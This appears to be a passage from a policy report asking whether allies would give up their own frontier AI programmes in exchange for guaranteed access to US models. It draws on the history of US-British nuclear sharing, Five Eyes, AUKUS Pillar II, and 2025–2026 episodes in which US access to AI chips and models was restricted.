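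Even allies that stayed non-nuclear kept the option of building a bomb. West Germany and Japan renounced nuclear weapons but kept the ability to enrich uranium and extract plutonium. According to one 1970 estimate, West Germany's reactors would within a few years produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year. A guarantor that won a pledge on frontier AI should expect its ally to hedge in the same way, with a model just below the agreed limit.

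## What Britain's privileged access to US nuclear technology shows

Britain has had more access to American nuclear weapons technology than any other ally. It has exchanged warhead designs with the United States since 1958 and arms its submarines with American missiles. An ally weighing an offer of access to frontier AI might well ask for something similar. But Britain got these terms only after building its own bomb, having earlier refused an American offer of bombs in return for cutting back its programme.

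### From wartime partner to outsider

Britain started its own nuclear weapons project early in the Second World War. In August 1943 Winston Churchill and President Roosevelt merged it with the American one, and many leading British scientists joined the combined effort. Under their agreement neither country could use the bomb without the other's consent, and in July 1945 Britain consented to its use against Japan.

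The two leaders had also agreed in 1944 to keep cooperating after the war. That promise did not bind later presidents, and within months of Roosevelt's death American officials could not find their copy. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which forbade sharing restricted nuclear data even with allies. Canada had recently exposed a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, as a spy, which hardened opinion in Washington. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) opens by calling the bomb's military significance evident but says that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would change society. Governments deciding whether to share frontier AI are similarly unsure of its civilian effects.

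The British government feared that the United States would turn inward and that Britain would cease to be a great power, so it restarted its own programme. In 1949 the United States offered to make American bombs available if Britain curtailed that work. Britain would have had them well before its own target date of late 1952, but only the components that war plans required would have been kept in Britain, with the rest in the United States and Canada. The British refused, on the grounds that depending on others for such weapons was not "compatible with our status as a first-class power".

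The British proposed to limit their programme in return for American bombs. Senior American officials and senators opposed the compromise, and it was dropped after the arrest in February 1950 of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Britain who had spied for the Soviet Union. The proposal is the closest nuclear precedent for the bargain proposed for AI. It failed because Britain disliked depending on another country and because the Americans did not trust Britain to keep secrets.

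Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952 and hoped the United States would be impressed enough to resume cooperation. Four weeks later, however, the Americans tested a thermonuclear device, which put them years ahead again. A policy paper in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954* still listed the design and manufacture of atomic weapons among the subjects to withhold from every foreign government, unless the national interest later required otherwise.

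### What Congress allowed in 1958

Two events in late 1957 changed American minds. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October, and Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear design in November. Between the two, Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, went to Washington and found the Americans badly shaken. President Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. Britain's own progress determined how much it could get from the negotiations that Sputnik had prompted.

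Eisenhower wanted wide discretion to cooperate with all the NATO allies, but the U.S. Congress (1958) allowed only some kinds of help to any ally that made "substantial and material contributions" to the common defence. It reserved the most sensitive kinds for allies that had "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".

| | Open to any contributing ally | Only for an ally with "substantial progress" |
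|---|---|---|
| **Information** | War planning, training, enemy capabilities, compatible delivery systems, military reactors | Data on atomic weapons, to improve the ally's own designs and production |
| **Equipment** | Military reactors, and non-nuclear parts of weapons systems that would add little to the ally's ability to make a bomb | Non-nuclear parts of the weapons themselves |
| **Nuclear material** | Fuel for military reactors | Material for weapons |

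The president had to find that each transfer posed no unreasonable risk, and Congress could block an agreement during a waiting period. Congress did not define "substantial progress" in the amendment, but only Britain qualified at the time. The condition remains in the U.S. Code.

The condition made sense as a safeguard. Legislators had questioned officials sharply about the spread of nuclear weapons, and helping a country that already had them would not create another nuclear power. But the condition also meant that an ally could get American weapon designs only after going a long way towards building a weapon itself.

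The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after the amendment became law. When their scientists met in August, the Americans described nine weapon designs and the British seven. The American atomic energy agency told Congress that some British advances would benefit the United States, so Britain had something to trade. Britain also saved money. A British bomb with a warhead based on an American design cost £500,000, while the earlier version cost £1.2 million.

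### Skybolt and Polaris

Britain also needed a way to deliver its warheads. It had been developing a ballistic missile called Blue Streak, but in 1960 it arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile launched from bombers. The United States would pay for development and charge Britain only the production cost of each missile. In return, Britain would let the United States base missile submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland. Once it had this deal, Britain cancelled Blue Streak.

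Britain gave up Blue Streak, its own ballistic missile, partly because it expected to get Skybolt from the United States. Cancelling Blue Streak was already attractive because a surprise attack could have destroyed it on the ground, and the prospect of Skybolt probably made the decision easier. Access to American technology had not stopped Britain from making a bomb, but after cancelling Blue Streak it did not return to building long-range ballistic missiles.

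In 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt because it no longer needed the missile. Britain had done nothing to provoke the cancellation, which left it with neither Skybolt nor Blue Streak. Macmillan met President Kennedy in the Bahamas that December. He turned down another air-launched missile and an offer to split the cost of finishing Skybolt, and asked for the submarine-launched Polaris instead. Kennedy at first insisted that Britain put its Polaris missiles into the proposed Multilateral Force, but gave way. Their joint statement, which the U.S. Navy dates to 21 December 1962, committed the British missiles to the defence of the Western alliance except when Britain decided that its "supreme national interests" were at stake.

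The two sides then argued about money. American officials expected the latest version of Polaris to cost more than $700 million to develop by 1968, and wanted Britain to pay a share. Macmillan refused an open-ended commitment and offered 5% on top of the price of each missile. He also sent word to Kennedy that the British government would probably fall if the deal broke down. Kennedy remarked that the 5% "was not the most generous offer he had ever heard of", but accepted it. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, applied the 5% to the fire control and navigation equipment as well, which added about £2 million to Britain's bill.

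The UK Government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963) took effect when Britain and the United States signed it on 6 April. Britain got the newest version of the Polaris missile, which was still under development, but the United States would not discuss the devices that help warheads get past missile defences. The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in June 1968.

### What Britain buys and what it controls

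In 1982 the two governments extended the Polaris agreement to cover Trident, the missile Britain uses today. Britain paid $116 million towards development in place of the 5% charge. It builds the submarines, makes the warheads, and draws the missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy. Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) explains that the missiles must return to the United States every few years for maintenance by their manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Britain also buys the aeroshells, the casings that protect its warheads as they re-enter the atmosphere. Although Britain makes the warheads, its National Audit Office found that most of the spending on developing and producing them had been in the United States.

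Britain alone decides whether to fire its nuclear weapons. The Polaris agreement gave the United States no veto, and the UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister* reports the government's position that the prime minister controls them. Britain had accepted much less control in February 1958, when it agreed to host American Thor missiles. That agreement (UK Government, 1958) kept the warheads in "full United States ownership, custody and control" and allowed either government to end the arrangement on six months' notice after five years.

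Britain is free to fire its nuclear weapons, but it depends on American help to sustain the force. In 2014 the Trident Commission, an independent panel led by senior politicians from Britain's three main parties, examined how long the force would survive without that help. *UK's nuclear deterrent entirely dependent on the US*, published by BASIC, the think tank that set up the commission, cites the journalist Richard Norton-Taylor's summary of the answer as "months at best". The commission still recommended keeping Trident (Grossman 2014, *The U.K. Is Fine With Its Fleet of Nuclear Subs*). Its members evidently thought an American cut-off was unlikely, or that the alternatives were worse.

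Britain has less protection against American decisions about shared facilities. It exploded 24 nuclear devices at the American test site in Nevada between 1962 and 1991. When President George H. W. Bush halted testing there in October 1992, British tests stopped too.

The 1958 agreement's clause on nuclear material and equipment, one of its most important parts, was also due to lapse at the end of 2024 unless the two governments renewed it, as they had done about every ten years. The clause covers the supply of enriched uranium, according to *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) by IPFM, a group of independent nuclear experts. In July 2024 the governments agreed to delete the expiry date, and the White House (2024) told Congress that every provision would become "indefinite in duration". The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the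 Amendment to the Agreement* defends the arrangement on the grounds that it greatly reduces Britain's costs while leaving the deterrent "operationally independent".

Even under an indefinite agreement, the United States can refuse some of what Britain wants. The text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) lets each country decide, after consulting the other, whether its weapons information is necessary to improve the other's designs. The two governments must settle disagreements by talking, without a court or arbitrator. Chatham House describes the agreement as difficult to terminate but warns that the United States could ignore it, or threaten to, as leverage.

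Britain has also agreed not to pass information or equipment it receives from the United States to another country without American authorisation, unless the United States has already given that country the same thing. In 1974 the CIA judged that much of Britain's sensitive nuclear and missile technology came from the United States, and that Britain therefore could not legitimately share it without permission. Privileged access gave the United States a say over whether British knowledge helped other countries get nuclear weapons, though it did not keep Britain from having its own.

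### France and the incentive to build

France built its nuclear force without this kind of help. Lanoszka points out that both countries feared American abandonment and acquired the bomb, but only France can maintain its weapons without American technology. That independence was expensive. The British Treasury expected four Polaris submarines to cost £314 million by 1972–73, or about $880 million at the 1963 exchange rate, whereas France had spent an estimated $8.4 billion on nuclear weapons by 1969. This comparison overstates Britain's savings, because the French figure covers the whole programme and the British one leaves out earlier spending on bombs, bombers and nuclear material. Still, Britain saved a great deal by being able to buy a finished missile for a 5% surcharge.

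It is harder to tell whether the 1958 condition encouraged other countries to seek nuclear weapons. France had started its programme before Congress changed the law, and West Germany had joined its project with France and Italy in 1957. The best evidence of the incentive comes from Britain, which had hoped as early as 1952 that a successful test would win back American cooperation. After 1958 any other ally could see that Britain had regained that cooperation by persisting.

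The same rule could have a stronger effect in AI. In the earlier invented example, an ally's best attempt at a frontier model cost 60 and gave only 50 in security, so it did better to build nothing. Now suppose that a guarantor gave its best access, worth another 30, only to allies that reached the frontier. If *q* is the ally's chance of getting there, the attempt is worth

50 + 30*q* − 60 = 30*q* − 10.

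An ally with a better than one-in-three chance of succeeding should now try. If the guarantor gave the same access only to allies that held back, holding back would be worth 30 and trying would lose 10.

A guarantor might still favour the 1958 rule, for the same reasons Congress did. Sharing frontier weights with an ally that already trains similar models barely increases the number of states with dangerous capabilities, and such an ally can offer research in return. An ally that has forgone frontier AI has less to trade and may have less practice at guarding secrets. To reward restraint, the guarantor would therefore have to share with allies that look like worse partners.

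### What carries over to AI

Britain's supply of missiles has lasted for more than sixty years, only partly because of a long contract. Britain also had an agreement on Skybolt, but the United States could cancel that missile easily because it was still in development and Britain had none to put into service. An AI developer could likewise retire a model for commercial reasons, without any quarrel between governments, and leave an ally that had closed its own programme without a replacement ready.

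Physical possession gives Britain more security, because once a submarine is at sea with its missiles and warheads, no American official can recall them. The closest equivalent in AI would be a copy of the model's weights in the ally's own data centre. In both cases the guarantor can withhold future supplies, but it cannot disarm the ally during a crisis.

Britain's nuclear force could last a few months without American help. It would still deter attack while it remained ready for use, so the government could use that time to negotiate or look for another supplier. An ally that relied on a guarantor's servers for AI would have less time, because a hospital or bank that uses a model all day would notice within minutes if it stopped. The ally would therefore need a working substitute in place beforehand.

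The Polaris agreement also created a daily working relationship. Each navy posted a project officer to the other's capital, and a joint steering group met regularly. People who know the other side's engineers can often settle a technical problem before it becomes political. An AI agreement could copy this at little expense by placing the ally's staff with the developer and the developer's staff in the ally's data centres.

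Britain's own contribution to the system is harder to reproduce. Britain makes warheads and submarines, so it controls how the missiles are used and employs scientists who can judge what the Americans tell them. An ally that had agreed not to train frontier models could still run its own data centres, adapt models to secret data and test them for hidden faults. This work would give it some control over how it used a model, but the pledge would leave its engineers with less experience of building one. Britain's comparable experience with weapons is part of what made it a capable partner.

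An ally that uses a model over the internet under an ordinary commercial contract has none of these protections. It contributes nothing the service needs to run, and it can lose access within days. Even the Thor agreement, under which the Americans kept the warheads, gave Britain five years of certainty and six months' notice after that.

The 1949 offer resembled internet access to a frontier model in that most of the weapons would have stayed in North America. Britain could refuse because it was about three years from a bomb of its own. An ally with a realistic path to a frontier model might refuse similar terms for AI and hold out for something closer to Polaris. Most allies have no such path, so they are more likely to accept what the guarantor offers and less able to negotiate better terms.

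## Sharing among close allies through Five Eyes and AUKUS

Britain's nuclear deal with the United States covers a single ally, but a guarantor that wanted to offer frontier AI to several allies, on better terms for some than for others, could use Five Eyes and AUKUS as models. Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. AUKUS is a pact that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021. Pillar I of the pact is meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced military technology, including AI.

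### How Five Eyes works

Britain and the United States intercepted enemy communications together during the Second World War, and in March 1946 they signed an agreement, now called UKUSA, to continue working together. In *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence for the United States, described the agreement as still the foundation of the two countries' cooperation.

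*Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) draws on records that the American government released after a lawsuit. Under the 1955 version of the agreement, the partners share all the signals intelligence they gather unless one of them asks to leave something out. They exchange raw intercepts, finished reports and the techniques behind them, "continuously, currently and without request". By 1993 the NSA gave Britain so much that officials thought listing it all would take too long, so they proposed listing what they withheld instead.

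Under most technology agreements, an ally receives only what a licence allows. An AI agreement based on Five Eyes would instead give an ally's agencies every new model as it came out, unless the guarantor named an exception.

The partners also divide the work. According to an NSA review from 1985, American and British staff agreed who would collect, process and report on each target, often without a formal document. Each agency placed analysts in the other's headquarters, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had direct access to NSA computers. At least one American liaison officer complained that some British staff on loan were lobbying for their own agency. The NSA refused to give one of them a post that would have revealed operations it did not share. An AI developer that took in an ally's engineers would likewise have to decide what they could see.

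New Zealand had little to offer when it became a full member of Five Eyes in 1956. Battersby and Ball (2023), in *The Phantom Eye*, doubt that it could then collect much intelligence that the other four members could not. Its main advantage was being close to the South Pacific, a region the United States did not consider important. Its value grew after it joined, as it opened listening stations in 1982 and 1989 and gained access to American technology. By the 2000s it was intercepting communications as far away as Pakistan and Iran.

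New Zealand's case is a more encouraging precedent for a weak ally than the American law of 1958, which reserved weapon designs for countries that had already made substantial progress on their own, because New Zealand got access before it was useful to its partners. But it became useful by building the capability they were sharing, which an ally that forgoes frontier AI promises not to do.

### Outer circles and the third-party rule

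The United States also works with many countries outside Five Eyes, on narrower terms. West Germany became one of these "third parties" in 1955. Make Tech Easier counts 33 of them and lists South Korea in a Pacific group that cooperates with Five Eyes. A third party may receive a lot of intelligence on a shared target, such as North Korea's army, without any general right to the rest.

Allies usually attach conditions to what they share. *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018), by the campaign group Privacy International, reprints terms from a 1961 agreement between Britain and the United States on protecting classified information. The recipient must not pass the information to a third government without the sender's approval, must protect it about as well as the sender does, and must not use it "for other than the purpose given".

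A guarantor could attach the same three conditions to a frontier model. The purpose rule would be especially useful because it could forbid the ally to train its own model on the frontier model's answers, though it would also be hard to enforce. An intelligence agency can sometimes recognise its own secret in another country's possession, but a developer may not be able to prove that a rival model was trained on its model's answers, particularly if the ally runs the original in its own data centre.

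Privacy International points out that governments have interpreted the third-party rule as covering oversight bodies, so a parliament may be unable to examine what its own agencies receive. If an ally's civil service relied on a guarantor's model under similar terms, the ally's parliament might need the guarantor's permission to investigate a serious error.

### When the United States cut access

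In 1984 New Zealand elected a government that banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports. The United States responded by withdrawing its defence guarantee and restricting the intelligence it shared. Battersby and Ball compare several contradictory accounts of what followed. In one, American intelligence "virtually ceased". In another, New Zealand was mostly, but not entirely, expelled. In a third, there were "four eyes only" papers and separate briefings, and New Zealand still received some signals intelligence but very little from American human sources.

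The accounts agree more on how New Zealand kept getting intelligence. British and Australian agencies supplied some, and the NSA seems to have worked around the ban in small ways. Battersby and Ball attribute this to the nature of Five Eyes, which they regard as a working arrangement between agencies rather than an alliance between governments. Full sharing did not resume until 2006.

New Zealand lost all of its military protection but kept part of its access. This somewhat supports the view that access is the better inducement, though the circumstances were unusual. The United States had little interest in the South Pacific at the time, so it lost little by withdrawing the guarantee.

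An ally that lost access to a frontier model might find it harder to cope than New Zealand did when it lost American intelligence. Britain and Australia could help New Zealand because they collected intelligence themselves, but no Five Eyes member other than the United States has its own frontier developer that could supply a replacement. An American company also could not get around an export ban, even in small ways, without breaking the law.

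The break with Ukraine was much shorter and more abrupt. Ukraine belongs to neither Five Eyes nor NATO, but it relied on American intelligence in its war with Russia, particularly to hit targets on Russian soil. The United States restricted sharing on 5 March 2025, after a hostile meeting between President Trump and President Zelensky, and the director of national intelligence confirmed on 12 March that the pause was over, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*. Between those dates, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a month's ceasefire, as *The US will resume Ukraine military aid and intelligence* (Kakissis, Kelemen and Beardsley, 2025) reported.

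Officials disagreed about how complete the pause was, and some thought that some sharing had continued, according to Semafor's *CIA director says US has paused intelligence-sharing with Ukraine*. Capital Brief cites a newspaper report that the United States also barred its allies from passing American intelligence to Kyiv. If that is right, Washington used the third-party rule to control what Britain and others did with intelligence they already held.

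New Zealand and Ukraine each lost access over a political disagreement with Washington, not for leaking secrets or misusing what they had received. The pause in Ukraine's access also put pressure on it to negotiate. An ally that kept every condition of an AI agreement could still lose access to the models over a disagreement about trade or a distant war.

Full members also face smaller restrictions. In August 2025 the United States reportedly withheld intelligence about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks from its Five Eyes partners. Former American officials quoted by Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) disagreed about how much this mattered. Steven Cash, formerly of the CIA, thought it could weaken the partners' shared understanding. Ezra Cohen, a former Pentagon intelligence official, said the five countries had always withheld a lot from one another, especially where their interests diverged.

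### A shared warning without shared models

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned that frontier AI would soon transform both cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They urged organisations to install security fixes faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who can reach critical ones and rehearse for a breach. They also praised how they share threat information, but did not promise one another access to the models that prompted the warning.

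Earlier that month, the US Commerce Department had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company had shut off access for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Because of those controls, the other four Five Eyes members had just lost two of the best tools for studying the danger when they issued the warning jointly with the United States.

In April OpenAI briefed American agencies and Five Eyes allies on GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for cyber defence, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI released the model under its own tiered programme, so the company decided which users got what, whereas under UKUSA intelligence agencies make that decision themselves.

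Governments can still overrule the companies. In late September the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, arguing that the United States should test American systems first. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that the companies did not object, and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Mythos 5.1. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that the White House had reversed the decision by 11 October. Britain's membership of Five Eyes and AUKUS did not prevent the interruption.

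### What AUKUS Pillar II has delivered

Pillar II has six technology areas: undersea systems, quantum technology, AI and autonomy, cyber, hypersonic weapons and defences against them, and electronic warfare. The partners have run trials in AI and autonomy every year since 2023.

| When and where | What the partners did |
|---|---|
| April 2023, England | Flew surveillance drones with jointly developed AI, retrained the models in flight and swapped them between the three countries' aircraft |
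| Late 2023, South Australia | Tested whether robotic vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected in a contested environment |
| 2024, United States | Ran AI programs in sequence to detect targets and support decisions |
| October 2024, Australia and the United States | Controlled each other's uncrewed systems from the far side of the Pacific |
| July 2025, Australia | Used uncrewed air, land and sea vehicles against a simulated amphibious landing |
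| March 2026, England | Shared drone data through a common command hub in near real time |

The first trial showed that a model built by three countries could run on any of their drones. AuManufacturing's *Defence AI autonomous system trial the first under AUKUS* describes this as one of several world firsts. This matters in a joint operation because an Australian drone could use an American model trained on a target that Australia had never seen. Later trials extended the idea to other machines and longer distances.

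The most practical result came in July 2025, when an Australian patrol aircraft used jointly built AI to analyse sound from sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. The algorithms can work with data from all three countries' sonobuoys. The Australian Department of Defence says the algorithms find submarines faster than human operators could alone, but gives no figures for how much faster or how often they are wrong.

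Delivery has been slower than announced. In December 2023 the three defence ministers said they intended to put the AI and autonomy technology into national programmes during 2024. The Australian department's list of Pillar II achievements, which runs to July 2026, still consists of exercises, trials and test flights, and describes none of the systems as in regular service. In October the partners were testing uncrewed and crewed vessels off California (Singsit, 2026, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*).

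*Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), an outside assessment published in December by the Australian think tank ASPI, reaches a similar conclusion. Bryce Barros, an ASPI fellow, credits the partners with building useful mechanisms for cooperation but warns that successful experiments do not by themselves give soldiers and sailors new equipment. Barros would start from a military problem the three countries share, check whether existing equipment could solve it, and aim experiments at whatever it could not solve. Barros would then judge success by how well the results met an agreed requirement and how long it took to get from stating the need to first use.

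The sums involved are also tiny compared with the billions that a single frontier model may soon cost. The three winners of one Pillar II competition, all companies based in Australia, received $6.2 million in total, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *AUKUS Pillar 2 Challenge winners announced* (2026). Pillar II has produced specialised military software, and it was not designed to give the three countries a general-purpose model.

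The partners did remove one large obstacle to sharing military technology. Until 2024 American companies needed a licence to send most of it even to Australia or Britain. From September that year the State Department exempted much of this trade between approved users. Some exports still need a licence, including long-range missile technology and some submarine technology. Commercial AI models fall under separate Commerce Department rules, so the exemption did not protect British and Australian users when Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026.

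AUKUS survived a Pentagon review in the second half of 2025. *AUKUS Turns Five* (Edel, 2026) judges that the partners have built "the scaffolding for deterrence" and now have to prove that it works. They have begun to concentrate on larger "signature projects". In the first, a British uncrewed submarine launched an unarmed torpedo off Scotland in September 2026. *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026) notes that the United States and Australia had developed the torpedo together. The test was mainly meant to prove that the weapon and the vessel could work together. Shephard's *Five years on* expects the next priorities to be common payloads, combat systems and electronic warfare.

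### Whether either arrangement suits a bargain over AI

Both arrangements reward members for contributing. A Five Eyes partner that collects more intelligence becomes more valuable to the others, and an AUKUS Pillar II partner gains from bringing a better drone or algorithm. Neither requires a member to give up an industry or stay out of a field. They can show how a guarantor might organise access, but they provide almost no evidence that access persuades an ally to forgo a technology.

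New Zealand comes closest to an exception. It has never created a foreign intelligence service like Britain's MI6, and has relied on its partners for intelligence from human sources. Nobody made this a condition of membership, and a small country might have decided against the expense anyway. But if the account of "four eyes only" papers is right, New Zealand lost American human intelligence, among other things, after it banned nuclear ships, and had no service of its own to make up the loss. It kept more of the signals intelligence, which it could also collect itself and share in return.

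An ally without a frontier model would have to contribute something else, such as data that the guarantor lacks. Australia's sonobuoy recordings are a good example, since software trained on three navies' data may recognise more submarines than software trained on one navy's. Such contributions would give the guarantor a reason to keep sharing even if the ally trained no frontier models.

Ownership is a harder problem. The agencies that signed UKUSA could commit to sharing intelligence because they owned it, but the American government does not own Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. To promise an ally permanent access, it would have to buy that access, pass a law requiring developers to supply it, or persuade the developers to sign the agreement too.

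The two groups also have the wrong members for this purpose. Japan, South Korea and Germany have the money and engineers to attempt more ambitious models, but belong to neither group. A guarantor that reserved its best models for the Five Eyes countries would mostly reward countries that were not going to compete, while giving those three another reason to build their own. One Japanese company already sells a system that switches between publicly available models, and advertises it as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Axios.

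Pillar II is easier to widen than Five Eyes because a country can join one project without joining the pact. Japan did this in July 2025, when it helped the three partners use underwater sound signals to direct a large uncrewed submarine. The partners had said the previous year that they would consult South Korea, Canada and New Zealand about taking part. An AI agreement could grow the same way, starting with a single task such as cyber defence and adding others as the ally kept its pledge.

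Germany might be harder to bring in. Kliman (2026), in *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration*, finds that many European governments are reconsidering their dependence on American technology, while Washington prefers selling weapons to developing them jointly. The two sides also disagree about using AI to choose targets. Kliman suggests starting with less contentious uses, such as logistics, cyber defence and the processing of surveillance data, and asks governments to decide which kinds of control they must keep and which they can share. A German government that made this distinction might accept an American model for military supply planning but refuse one for its tax records.

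The G7 would include more of the right countries, since its members include Japan, Germany and France, where Mistral is based. Its leaders have discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models to help them strengthen their cyber defences, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. South Korea is not a member, so it would need a separate invitation.

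## Whether allies can rely on access to US models

A national model programme takes years to rebuild, so an ally should trade one for access to American models only if it expects the access to last. Between January 2025 and October 2026, the US government changed the terms of allies' access to American chips or models at least seven times. These changes are the best evidence so far of how the United States treats friendly customers when it is worried about its own security. They did not break a bargain over frontier AI, because the United States had never asked those allies to forgo it in return for access.

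### A ranking of countries that lasted four months

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, eighteen close allies got preferential access to advanced AI chips, countries under American arms embargoes got almost none, and everyone else faced caps on the computing power they could import. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time.

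The rule's tiers did not match America's alliances. Japan, South Korea and Germany were in the top tier, but Poland, which had the same NATO guarantee as Germany, was in the middle tier and had worse access to chips. Allies in the middle tier were among the rule's critics.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025 and did not replace it. This removed the caps on middle-tier allies, but also the written statement of top-tier allies' privileges. After that, an ally's access depended on separate deals and on decisions about particular models.

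### Who got Mythos in the spring of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos to a small group of companies and agencies through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and members could use it to repair their own systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that who else should have access remained contentious after the release.

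Britain was among the first to get access to Mythos. Its AI Security Institute evaluated the model that month and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, saying that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Anthropic offered the European Union access only in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and no European bank had the model in mid-June, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

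Britain got access before the EU, even though the EU is a far bigger market, probably because British testers could tell Anthropic something useful about the model. An ally that forgoes frontier AI could still build a testing institute like Britain's, since testing a model does not require training one.

### The cut-off of 12 June

Anthropic launched two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The same day, Anthropic announced that it would disable the models for all customers because it could not otherwise be sure of complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

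The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws and that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. It had a commercial interest in saying so. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not easily check the government's account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

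American export law already covered software, but according to Tech Policy Press, it was designed for the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another. Here the government applied it to a service that customers were using continuously. Allies had worried mainly about their next shipment of chips, but now the same law could cut off a service their companies already relied on. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, customers who reached the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic and the platforms could not prevent the cutoff.

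Some Europeans saw the loss of access as a US kill switch used against them. IAPP disputes this, arguing that officials were probably trying to address a safety problem and that export control was the only legal tool immediately available. Americans also lost access, which supports that reading. This is only partly reassuring, because a hospital in an allied country loses the model regardless of Washington's intent.

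The damage was also limited. All of Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could switch to a slightly older one. Cyber defenders had more to lose because they wanted the newest capabilities, and CEPA argues that the measure, which was designed to stop attackers, hurt these defenders.

### The "trusted partners" talks and the return of access

G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, delegates talked, mainly with US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. One of the diplomats who described the talks to Reuters said the partners could be countries or companies. The difference matters for a bargain over AI because a company, unlike a government, cannot promise that its country will not train frontier models.

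B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reported that the summit ended with a joint statement promising closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of AI. The G7 has no formal powers, and there is no public sign that it adopted the scheme.

Lutnick used the same phrase in a letter of 26 June, which allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Chatham House notes that the companies and agencies in this first group were all American. For a few days, therefore, only American organisations had the model back. This discriminated against allies more clearly than the original cut-off, which had applied to everybody.

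On 30 June Lutnick wrote that exports of the two models no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to offer Mythos 5 to more organisations, including foreign ones. According to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, Project Glasswing included about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by early July, with the EU among the participants.

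The restored service came with conditions. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and it tightened Fable 5's safeguards. CyberScoop reports that the company expected the new safeguards to flag harmless routine coding requests more often, which would make the model less useful for defence. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. An ally that had signed contracts with both companies as a precaution would have found the best model from each restricted in the same month.

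### The dispute over British testing

Unlike most allies, Britain had kept the privilege of testing American models before their release. Four days after the June order, a British minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute had been one of a handful of organisations to examine both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in advance. The government had used what it learned to advise British companies on their defences. That advice was still useful after the cut-off, but early testing did not stop British users from losing access.

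In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked developers to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not previously denied Britain early access, since the institute had tested Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch.

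The interruption began before the request became public. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had to answer questions about it in Parliament.

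By 11 October the White House had reversed its request. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, roughly the time between the first reports of the request and of its reversal. The paper also points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on the developers' goodwill. In October the White House told American developers that they could share models with Britain if they wished, but it gave Britain no right to them.

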